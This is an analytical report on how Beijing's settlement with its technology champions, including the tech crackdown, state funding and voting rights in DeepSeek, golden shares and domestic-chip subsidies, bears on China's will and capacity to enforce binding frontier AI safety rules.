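# How Beijing's Bargains with Its Technology Champions Affect Binding AI Safety Rules in China

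## What happened between Beijing and its technology firms?

China's government punished the country's largest technology companies between late 2020 and 2022, then made peace with them over the next few years. It now relies on them, and on newer artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as DeepSeek, to compete with the United States. Does that settlement make Beijing more or less willing to impose safety duties on the companies that build its most capable AI models? The answer depends on what the state could make those companies do, and on what it would choose to require when doing so hurts another of its goals.

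A state champion is a private or state-owned firm that the government backs because national goals depend on its success. Developing such champions is core to Beijing's economic plan as the property market, which once drove about a quarter of growth, declines, according to The Japan Times. Under the mostly unwritten state-champion bargain, the firm serves state goals and receives capital, market access and regulatory tolerance in return.

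### The crackdown

For years regulators mostly left internet companies alone. Yan (2025), reviewing the book *High Wire* by the competition lawyer Angela Huyue Zhang, describes how the firms grew by working around the law until Alibaba and Tencent became a duopoly whose payment systems shut each other out.

This ended with Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Ant planned to list its shares on 5 November 2020 and expected to raise $35 billion, which DW's *Shanghai stock exchange suspends record-breaking Ant IPO* (2020) called the biggest share offering ever. In October, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly complained that China was regulating the future with yesterday's methods. Three days before the planned listing, regulators summoned Ant's controlling shareholder and its two top executives. At such a meeting (*yuetan*), officials tell a firm to correct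 its conduct, often without a formal penalty. The next day the exchange suspended the listing. It gave thin grounds in its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020). It cited the summons itself and a changed regulatory environment for financial technology, because of which Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing. The exchange did not accuse Ant of breaking any law.

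The fines came later.

| Firm | Date | Regulator | Fine | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 2021 | Market regulator (SAMR) | 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Abuse of market dominance |
| Meituan (food delivery) | October 2021 | Market regulator (SAMR) | 3.442 billion yuan ($533 million) | Abuse of market dominance |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | July 2022 | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | Breaches of the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |
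| Ant Group | July 2023 | Central bank and other financial regulators | 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) | Breaches of rules on consumer protection, payments, money laundering and corporate governance |

Alibaba's fine was three times the previous Chinese antitrust record, set by the American chipmaker Qualcomm's fine in 2015. The law allows fines of 1% to 10% of annual sales (Caixin, 2021), and the regulator chose 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales, a figure that CMS, a law firm, confirms from the decision. Meituan paid about 3%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet giant Meituan fined over 3.4b yuan for monopoly conduct* (2021). Even in the middle of the campaign, the antitrust fines stayed in the lower half of the legal range. Didi was treated more harshly, with a fine that exceeded 4% of annual revenue against a legal maximum of 5%, as calculated in Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration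 of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). Ant's fine came last and did the least damage. Fortune (2023) compared it with the 9.6 billion yuan that Ant had earned in a single quarter.

The CAC, which fined Didi, now leads the regulation of generative AI. Didi listed in New York in mid-2021 although regulators had recommended a delay. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, and Didi's apps were removed from Chinese app stores. A year later the CAC announced 16 violations covering 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including 107 million facial recognition records, and fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the announcement, the CAC also accused the company of "feigning compliance" and kept its national security findings secret.

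The CAC said Didi's violations began in June 2015, seven years before it fined the company. The delay is partly explained by the law, which gave the state more power to punish Didi while the case was running. Two of the three statutes that the CAC invoked took effect in September and November 2021, after the review had opened. One of them, the Personal Information Protection Law, sets the 5% ceiling.

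Private tutoring companies fared worst. In July 2021 the government ordered them to restrict their business and convert to nonprofits. The order wiped out billions of dollars in market value, even though it included no fine.

Investors lost far more than the firms paid in penalties. Between November 2020 and July 2023, the Hong Kong shares of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost roughly $1.1 trillion in value, according to *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023), a Reuters report in the Inquirer. The four fines in the table total about $5.5 billion, or 0.5% of that loss. The comparison is rough, since Didi and Ant are not among the five companies and China's Covid controls were slowing the whole economy. Still, the size of the gap suggests that investors were much more worried about further intervention than about the fines already imposed.

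The name "tech crackdown" is partly misleading, because the campaign fell on consumer internet platforms. In an early 2023 forum held by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, a Leiden University lecturer said that robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology and corporate software had been nearly or completely untouched. Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Among today's AI developers, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went through the campaign, while DeepSeek was founded too late to be affected, in 2023.

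### The rapprochement

Beijing's tone changed in December 2022, when China's leaders promised at their annual economic policy conference to "support platform enterprises in leading development, job creation and international competition". Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, translated the pledge and noted that the official summary left out antitrust. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's Communist Party secretary, said the clean-up of 14 platforms' financial businesses was basically complete, according to Caixin's *China Wraps Up Two-Year Tech Crackdown, Top Official Says* (2023). Regulators let Didi sign up new users again a week later, Fortune (2023) reported.

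Some specialists were not convinced. A contributor to the DigiChina forum from the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out that Guo could speak only for finance, and that neither the CAC nor the market regulator had announced anything similar. Ant had had to sell half of its lending business to state companies, and Jack Ma had lost control of Ant. MERICS, a German research institute on China, concluded that the punitive phase was ending while the state set up continuous control over internet companies. That reading has held up well, as regulators have become calmer but the firms have not regained their old freedom.

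Under the new arrangement, Beijing both fined and praised its technology firms within a week in July 2023. On a Friday, the financial regulators announced Ant's fine, and the central bank fined Tencent's payment arm, Tenpay, nearly 3 billion yuan, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). The central bank also said the platforms had fixed most of their main problems. The following Wednesday, the state planning commission praised Tencent and Alibaba for their contributions to innovation.

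Xi Jinping, China's leader, made the reconciliation public on 17 February 2025, when he and the premier met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counted 31 entrepreneurs, including many founders of "hard tech" companies in fields such as chips, AI, new energy and robotics. Six spoke. Five ran hard tech companies (Huawei, BYD, Will Semiconductor, Unitree and Xiaomi), and the sixth came from agriculture. Jack Ma and the heads of Tencent and Meituan also attended, as did DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose models had triggered a sell-off in American technology shares a few weeks before (Gordon, 2025, *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*). Baidu lost $2.4 billion in market value after observers who studied the footage closely did not spot its founder, according to DealStreetAsia's *Baidu shares slide amid speculation after founder misses meeting with Xi*.

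Xi promised help with financing and unpaid debts. According to RIETI, he also promised to curb excessive supervision and reduce fines and inspections. In return, he called on entrepreneurs to show patriotism and contribute to "Chinese modernization", according to the state media report *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (Mo, 2025).

Gordon notes that officials had ended their regulatory blitz years before the meeting, so it mostly confirmed an existing policy. Xi had held a similar meeting in 2018, where he told business leaders that he was there to boost their confidence, and the crackdown followed two years later. The economist James Reilly warned in Daily Sabah's *China signals fresh support for tech sector but concerns remain* that, with so few checks on the leadership, the friendlier attitude "could reverse at a moment's notice".

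Legislators then tried to back the promise with law. On 30 April 2025 they adopted the 78-article Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025) presented it as the country's first fundamental law for the private sector. Article 45 bars new rules that affect private firms from applying retroactively. Article 61 prohibits unlawful fees and fines, and Articles 71 to 73 make officials personally liable to sanctions when their departments unlawfully mistreat private businesses. Chen writes in *China’s new private sector law takes aim at ‘profit-driven’ enforcement* that the law also bans "profit-driven" enforcement, a provision meant to rein in local authorities.

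In *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley (2025) finds that the law requires little that earlier laws did not. The drafters dropped a clause that would have required governments to report regularly to legislatures on their treatment of private firms. The government owes a firm compensation when officials break a specific commitment to it, but apparently not when a general change of policy destroys its business, so the tutoring companies would still get nothing. Firms can sue, but they seldom want a dispute with their regulators.

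The law takes little power away from AI safety regulators. It targets unlawful and retroactive enforcement, so a safety duty with a proper legal basis, applied from the day it takes effect, would not violate any of the articles above. If the rapprochement holds regulators back, the reason is political rather than legal.

*China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted on the website QOSHE, gives the plainest account of the resulting deal, in which firms receive regulatory stability and commit themselves to the party's rules and policy goals. Its main example is Alibaba, which turned to AI models, cloud computing and chips after Beijing stopped it from building a rival to the state banks. The deal also includes state investment in AI firms.

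### Who promotes and who polices

China has no single AI regulator, though the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. It oversees online content, has led the writing of most AI-specific rules, and runs the procedures through which companies register algorithms and generative AI services. In April 2026 it opened a national campaign against unlawful AI applications. Like the CAC, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has a policing role. It handles competition and consumer protection, including false claims about what an AI product can do.

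The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, mainly promotes industry. It supports AI infrastructure and praised Tencent and Alibaba in 2023. It also helped draft the Private Economy Promotion Law, according to the legislative record in NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy*.

According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the main task of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is to develop the industry, but it also works on AI standards and jointly issued the rules on ethics review that took effect in March 2026. An official there who tightens a rule may slow the growth that the ministry has to deliver. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the main AI safety standards and frameworks. It does not face this conflict, but it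 also lacks the ministry's power and cannot fine anyone.

None of the four fines in the table came from MIIT or the NDRC.

### Which rules bind

A rule is binding if breaking it carries a legal or administrative penalty. Chinese documents on AI often look alike and use the same firm language, so it helps to know how much legal force each one has.

| Rung | Who writes it | Example | Does it bind? |
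|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Regulation on critical information infrastructure | Yes |
| Departmental measure | CAC, MIIT and other departments | Interim Measures for generative AI | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authority | Technical standard for labelling AI-generated content | Yes |
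| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authority, often through TC260 | Security requirements for generative AI services | Not by itself |
| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No |
| Pledge | Companies or industry bodies | Voluntary safety commitments | No |

Binding and voluntary measures are less distinct in practice than they appear in the last column. Companies may legally ignore a recommended standard, but regulators consult it when judging whether a company has complied with a binding rule. Legal 500 describes such standards as widely used in this way.

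A rule's legal rank also matters because it limits the penalties the rule can carry. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a department that writes its own measure can attach only warnings, public criticism and capped fines to it. Heavier penalties require a statute or a State Council regulation. The fines on Alibaba, Meituan and Didi, each at least 3% of sales, were all based on statutes.

China has no dedicated AI statute. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article directing the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but the article gives companies no detailed duties. The main instrument for large models is therefore still a set of departmental rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services,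 in force since August 2023. Much of their legal force comes from the data and cybersecurity statutes, and they do not cover research and development that the public cannot use.

### Capacity and will

The Interim Measures deal mostly with unlawful content, training data and personal information. A frontier AI safety obligation, by contrast, requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. A company could meet all of China's censorship requirements without doing anything about these risks.

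Whether Beijing would enforce such a duty depends on its capacity to make firms comply and its will to do so when that would set back other goals. During the crackdown, it halted the largest share offering in history and turned an industry into nonprofits by decree, so it can surely order an AI developer to withdraw a product from the Chinese market. Its technical capacity is less certain. To build the Didi case, the CAC needed access to the company's data and enough time to count it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator needs specialists, tests and an agreed level of danger at which to step in, none of which the campaign against the platforms required.

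Beijing's will to regulate is harder to observe. In 2021 it accepted enormous losses in market value for the sake of financial stability, competition and data security, and two years later it wanted growth and innovation from the same companies. The reasons for these swings in priorities are disputed. A lack of public penalties does not reveal Beijing's priorities either. If the CAC never fines an AI developer over a severe risk, it may be protecting a champion, it may have no binding rule to apply, or it may have settled the matter in an unannounced summons.

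## What do the state and the AI firms give each other?

No one has published the terms of the bargain between the state and the AI firms. Share registers and company charters record parts of it, and journalists have learned other parts from people close to the deals. Analysts have inferred the rest, mostly from timing. State shareholdings are the best documented part. The register shows how much of an AI company the state owns, and the charter sometimes shows what say the state has in the company's decisions.

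### State capital and the national AI fund

A Chinese start-up raising large sums at home will struggle to avoid state investors. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data from Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth have both retreated. State money now reaches companies through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds, so a start-up can have several state investors that answer to different superiors.

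Fortune (2026) describes the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as one of the funds that spearhead Beijing's efforts in the sector. It buys shares, so the state owns part of the company, which it would not if it gave a grant. People easily confuse it with the older China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, and the press expected the wrong fund to invest in DeepSeek.

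### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also started, paid for everything (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In May, Fortune (2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor in the company's first outside round and wrote that the check had come from the Chinese government. A month later, however, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tencent put in about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and the national AI fund roughly 1 billion.

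The second round, in October, was twice as large as the first, and state investors supplied 27% of it, up from about 2%. It brought in what The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* calls some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. The Information obtained details of the deal, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised in Chinese.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) | Both |
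|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan | 156.5 billion yuan |
| State share | about 2% | about 27% | about 19% |
| State money | about 1.0 billion yuan | about 28.5 billion yuan | about 29.5 billion yuan |
| Of which national AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan | about 2 billion yuan |
| State share without Liang's 20 billion | about 3% | about 27% | about 22% |

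The last row matters because Liang was investing in his own company. Excluding his contribution, the state supplied a bit more than a fifth of the money. That is a lot for one company to take from the state, but it is far below the 90% that Zerone reports for the private-equity market. The first figure covers capital raised by one firm and the second covers capital committed across a market, but the gap is so wide that DeepSeek clearly depends on the state less than most Chinese start-ups do.

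The national AI fund's billion was all of the state money in the first round. The fund put in the same amount again in October, so the jump to 27% came from other investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership that holds the second-round money. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of it, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion. On that basis, China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each paid about 8 billion, a fund linked to the insurer China Life 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion, two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC 2 billion between them, and a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC 1.7 billion. With the national AI fund's billion, these come to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27.2% of the round. That is close enough to the reported share to suggest that The Information counted the same investors.

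Most of the state's money in DeepSeek therefore comes from telephone operators and financial companies, which have commercial reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services to businesses and would like to offer them good models. The share register doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing told them to buy. According to 杨, a large part of the investors bought in partly to support Chinese models, while others cared about working with DeepSeek or about returns.

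Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had still not disclosed how much it had raised when the new shareholders appeared in the company register in November. The register confirms who the investors are and what stakes they hold, but the sums and the valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) come from press reports.

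### How many votes the state got

Very few of DeepSeek's outside investors have a vote. In the first round, they had to invest through a limited partnership in which a general partner controlled by Liang makes the decisions. They gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed on a stock exchange sooner. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the second round also gave investors no voting rights, so China Mobile and the other state companies have no vote either.

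The register entry of 17 November 2026, which 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) reproduces, shows how little this leaves for the state.

| Shareholder | Stake in DeepSeek | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en (partnership that predates the rounds) | 49.70% | Liang, who owned about three quarters of it in April |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | 17.27% | General partner, 99% owned by Liang |
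| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 7.04% | The same general partner |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The state |

The three-quarters figure is calculated from Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*, which called Liang the company's actual controller and put his effective ownership at 84.3% before any outsider invested. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts it at about 67.4% after both funding rounds. Liang kept almost all of his control while selling a good part of the company's future profits.

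The state, by contrast, has a larger economic interest in DeepSeek than its voting power reflects. State investors own about 26% of the second-round partnership, which gives them 4.6% of DeepSeek. Adding the national AI fund's direct stake brings the state's economic interest to about 5%, but it can vote with less than a tenth of that. China's Company Law requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, according to Digital Today, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one. The fund has 0.39%, far too little to block a decision on its own.

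The fund's reasons for insisting on votes that can't decide anything are unclear. The commentary in 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) suggests that Liang opened a voting channel for the state on matters of computing power, which would reflect how highly Beijing ranks that resource. This is a guess, and the commentary acknowledges that nobody has officially confirmed the deal terms. Another possibility is that the fund simply refused to put public money into a private partnership run by the founder. According to 杨, at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules prohibited such a structure. A direct shareholder also has a legal right to see certain company records, while 杨 reports that DeepSeek gave its second-round investors little material.

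The state investors also had little bargaining power. People familiar with the deal told 杨 that DeepSeek screened the proposed investors and turned at least one away, and that most of those who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. That Beijing let the company dictate the conditions suggests that state equity is not its way of controlling DeepSeek.

Beijing may not need shares, however, because it has other means of influence. Regulators and the Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped Ant's listing in 2020, not a state shareholder. DeepSeek is now reportedly preparing to list on the STAR Market, the same exchange's board for technology companies. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites market reports that the company plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027, with CITIC Securities, one of its largest state investors, handling the preparations. A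 listing would free the first-round investors from their lock-up. For the next year or so, officials who can delay that listing have far more influence over DeepSeek than a fund with 0.39% of the votes.

### Golden shares

The state once got much more influence for much less money through special management shares, usually called golden shares, which are small state holdings with extra rights written into the company's charter. The idea dates to a 2013 reform proposal by Xi Jinping, under which a government fund would take a minority stake in a media company and keep some control while the company grew with private capital. In May 2017, the CAC ordered online news services to adopt the special management system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). A year earlier, the media regulator had advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the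 right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, is the best documented case, because the Financial Times saw the company's papers. In April 2021 a fund connected to the CAC and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. They gained the right to nominate one of its three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the unit's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but not on content. The unit needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its chief censor. He can also chair the "content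 safety committee" or choose who does.

The state's power inside a company depends on the company's charter, and on how badly the company needs the regulator's goodwill when the charter is written, more than on how much the state invests. The state got a director and a veto over the chief censor at ByteDance for 2 million yuan. It paid 29.5 billion yuan at DeepSeek, nearly 15,000 times as much, and got 0.39% of the votes and no reported board seat. ByteDance agreed to its terms in the same month that Alibaba received its record fine, while DeepSeek negotiated as the country's most celebrated AI developer, with more investors than it could accept.

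Other golden shares are harder to interpret. Weibo's listing document on HKEXnews confirms that WangTouTongDa owns 1% of the unit that holds some of Weibo's key licences. Sayari traces WangTouTongDa to a fund under the CAC. In January 2023 another CAC vehicle took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. People involved told the Financial Times that the purpose was to tighten control over content on the Youku video service and the UCWeb browser. Tencent lobbied for a state investor from its home city, Shenzhen, and a CAC vehicle bought into one of its subsidiaries in October 2023. The state investor in Kuaishou, a short-video company, came from Beijing's municipal broadcaster, which Kuaishou said had no veto over its business.

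Angela Zhang concluded in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and in Weibo's parent company, Sina, gave the government a director, vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say on content. Some other 1% stakes may not carry these powers. Sayari warns that Chinese corporate records don't identify golden shares, so researchers look for clues, such as a new director who shares a name with a CAC official. Many state holdings carry no special rights. The CAC's investment fund has put money into more than 40 technology companies, including the AI developer SenseTime, but Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* judges that most of these holdings are not golden shares.

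Like a golden share, the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is small and carries rights that the other outside investors lack. It seems otherwise different, because the fund's votes are in proportion to its shares and no report mentions it having power over content or appointments.

The golden shares whose terms are known were written for media companies. A director whose approval is needed to appoint the chief censor can keep a banned subject off Douyin, but he has no particular duty to ask whether a model could help someone write malware. A charter that requires state approval for an editor-in-chief could also require it before the release of a powerful model, although none of the documented cases does this.

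### Computing power and domestic chips

The state helps AI firms with computing on the condition that they use Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half, but only at sites that use Chinese processors, such as those from Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the beneficiaries. Sites still running Nvidia's advanced chips get no discount (investingLive, 2025).

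The subsidy offsets part of a cost that the state itself imposed. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September. The Chinese replacements use more power for the same work, and several companies complained to regulators about the cost. Local governments then competed to attract data centres with cheap energy and cash, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*. At half price, a data centre's electricity bill rises only if its new chips use more than twice as much power. The discount does not make up for longer training times on weaker hardware.

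This is the part of the bargain closest to an open trade. The firms help create a market for Chinese chips, and public money covers some of their losses. It also shows that the firms can get results by complaining, at least when they ask for compensation and don't challenge the order.

DeepSeek still depends on American chips. While it was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries, according to figures from The Information cited in 智东西. The increase was one reason DeepSeek sought billions more by doubling the size of the round. DeepSeek is useful as proof that Chinese developers can compete, but it has not yet delivered self-reliance in hardware.

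### Contracts, data and tolerance

The evidence for the state's other contributions is much weaker. Public contracts are a plausible benefit, since ministries, hospitals and state companies all buy software and have political reasons to buy it from Chinese firms. DeepSeek's new shareholders make such contracts more likely. 刘 describes the telephone operators as a link to cloud services and business customers, and many of those customers belong to the state. That link could bring in orders, but it isn't evidence of signed contracts, and the reports on the funding rounds give no figure for DeepSeek's sales to public bodies.

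The transfer of data from companies to the state is better documented than the reverse. In January 2023 the transport ministry announced a platform that would bring together Alipay, WeChat and dozens of ride-hailing services. Its stated purpose was to protect users' data, but RANE, a risk analysis firm, read it as part of a plan to give the government oversight of data flows. Officials may well share public data with favoured AI developers in return, but this is an assumption.

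Of the things the state and the firms exchange, regulatory tolerance matters most for safety rules and is the least documented. The most direct statement of it is Xi's promise in February 2025 to reduce fines and inspections, which he addressed to private business as a whole. For individual firms, analysts rely on timing. RANE noted that state entities bought golden shares in Alibaba subsidiaries in the same few weeks around the start of 2023 in which regulators eased up on Ant and Didi. The state appears to have loosened outside supervision in exchange for a seat inside the companies, but no published document connects the two, and the government had an obvious separate motive for easing up because the economy had grown by only 3% in 2022. RANE also forecast that AI companies would enjoy state resources and smoother licensing.

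### What the firms give back

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "frugal innovation" and "self-reliance" among the usual labels for the country's AI development. DeepSeek made both labels popular by building competitive models under American export restrictions. It lets anyone download its models, and it charges so little for access that outside companies can't make money by undercutting it, according to a commentary in 虎嗅网. Both practices suit the government, which wants AI in every factory and office.

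It is unclear whether DeepSeek keeps its prices low and its models free to help the government. Jiang reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Low prices and free models also win users and developers, so a company with no political aims might have chosen the same strategy. The second-round investors include the appliance maker Midea, the carmaker Geely, the phone maker vivo and the delivery company Meituan, all of which have products they could put a model into. If they do, DeepSeek will have helped Beijing spread AI through the economy by making ordinary business deals.

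Content control is different because ByteDance's charter makes it an obligation and puts a named official in charge. Loyalty is the vaguest item on the list. According to Sayari, ByteDance's editor-in-chief was also secretary of its Communist Party committee, so one person oversaw both content and the party's organisation in the company. There is much less evidence about DeepSeek. Liang has rarely appeared in public since the February 2025 meeting with Xi, which could reflect either discipline or a founder's longstanding dislike of publicity.

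### Three kinds of champion

ByteDance, DeepSeek and the publicly listed AI developer Zhipu all count as champions, but the state has different leverage over each.

In China, ByteDance makes its money from apps that reach a huge audience and need licences to operate. The state cares mainly about what people see and read on those apps, and it has a director in the unit that holds the licences. ByteDance says this unit has no input into its global operations. The company also runs large data centres, so it buys domestic chips and receives cheap power. It was a big consumer platform during the crackdown years, so its managers have seen what regulators can do to companies like theirs.

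DeepSeek has no such past, and the state has treated it as an asset since its models became famous. The company needs capital and chips more than broadcasting licences. Its founder controls nearly all the votes, so an official who wants something from DeepSeek has to persuade only one person.

Zhipu has had state backing for longer than DeepSeek, and Chen names both companies among those whose financing histories show the state as a common investor. Zhipu is also publicly listed. In June 2026 the market valued it at $95 billion, compared with $59 billion for DeepSeek at the time and $17.7 billion for MiniMax, another listed Chinese developer. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares later fell sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-ups ended. If a new safety duty delayed one of Zhipu's models, its share price would fall the same day, and the state funds that hold its shares would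 lose money along with the other shareholders. DeepSeek's investors won't have a daily share price to watch until it lists.

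## Why might the bargain weaken enforcement, and why might it strengthen it?

State shareholders would lose money if a model were delayed, which is the obvious reason to expect weak enforcement but probably not the most important one. Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote *High Wire*, thinks China's AI rules are deliberately lenient, and state shareholding is only a small part of her explanation.

### Strategic leniency

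In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang focuses more on what people learn from Chinese law than on how it coerces them, which is what most scholars study. She draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that laws change behaviour partly by showing people what others expect and by giving them something to coordinate around. This matters a great deal in China because officials and judges answer to the leadership and interpret vague rules according to what they think the leaders want. The Interim Measures came out softer than their draft, and Zhang thinks officials and investors read this as a sign that the leaders wanted growth.

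Judges seem to be responding to Beijing's support for AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which American authorities have generally refused to do. The presiding judge later said that copyright would encourage people to create with AI and so help the technology develop.

Zhang gives several reasons for the leniency. The state makes AI policy, invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has no strong commitment to strict rules. American chip controls have sharpened the rivalry, and China's economy slumped in 2023. Harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet threatened political stability. The CAC has stayed strict only on censorship. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang predicted that the authorities might prosecute individuals who make deepfakes but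 would protect large firms such as Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax.

The exception for censorship limits Zhang's argument. Beijing is lenient about harms that it doesn't see as a threat to its rule. If the leadership came to see loss of control over AI as such a threat, her reasoning implies that it would enforce safety rules strictly. Zhang also wrote in early 2024, when Chinese developers were clearly behind, and the need to catch up has been less pressing since DeepSeek's success.

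Strict rules may not slow growth much. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) carries the subtitle "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." That is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation kills an industry. But if the rules were as soft as Zhang says, the companies' success under them is weak evidence of how much a demanding safety test would slow growth.

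Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once an AI danger is "clear and present", because failing to do so would hurt the party's legitimacy. But she worries that severe AI risks may remain speculative until the damage is irreversible. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she warns that lax regulation today could lead to a regulatory crisis later, because Chinese regulators tend to wait to act until a problem is serious and expensive to fix.

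Zhang also points out that the rules leave much AI development alone. Baidu's founder said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had regulatory approval. Many of the rest were surely weak or never meant for the public, so the gap exaggerates the danger. The lack of safety testing is more troubling. She cites a finding that some leading Chinese models, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous abilities. Skipping those tests mattered little for models of that strength, but it would matter much more for today's stronger models.

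### Owners, local officials and what the firms know

The state has relatively little money at stake in its AI champions. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that state shareholdings in 15 government-named champions averaged 6.17% in December 2024, and that ten of the 15 had none. These figures mostly cover parent companies, so they miss golden shares in subsidiaries. If a safety duty cut DeepSeek's reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan by a tenth, the state, with an economic interest of about 5%, would lose roughly 3 billion yuan, less than half of Ant's fine. A government that put up with the market losses of 2021 could easily bear that.

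Individual agencies and officials face a sharper conflict. The CAC regulates several companies in which its own fund owns shares. Local officials are promoted partly for growth and technological upgrading, and Cheng and Lim find that these officials relax or postpone rules to attract prominent firms. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on who is liable when one crashes. Baidu had more than 400 in the city by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. In Shenzhen, Meituan began commercial trials of delivery drones in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023.

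These cases may not generalise to large models. A city can issue permits for its own streets, but the CAC and other central bodies write the rules for generative AI, so a mayor has less room to waive them. State investors can still help a firm with the central government. Zhang told The Wire China that well-connected investors give a company "a protective shield" when something goes wrong.

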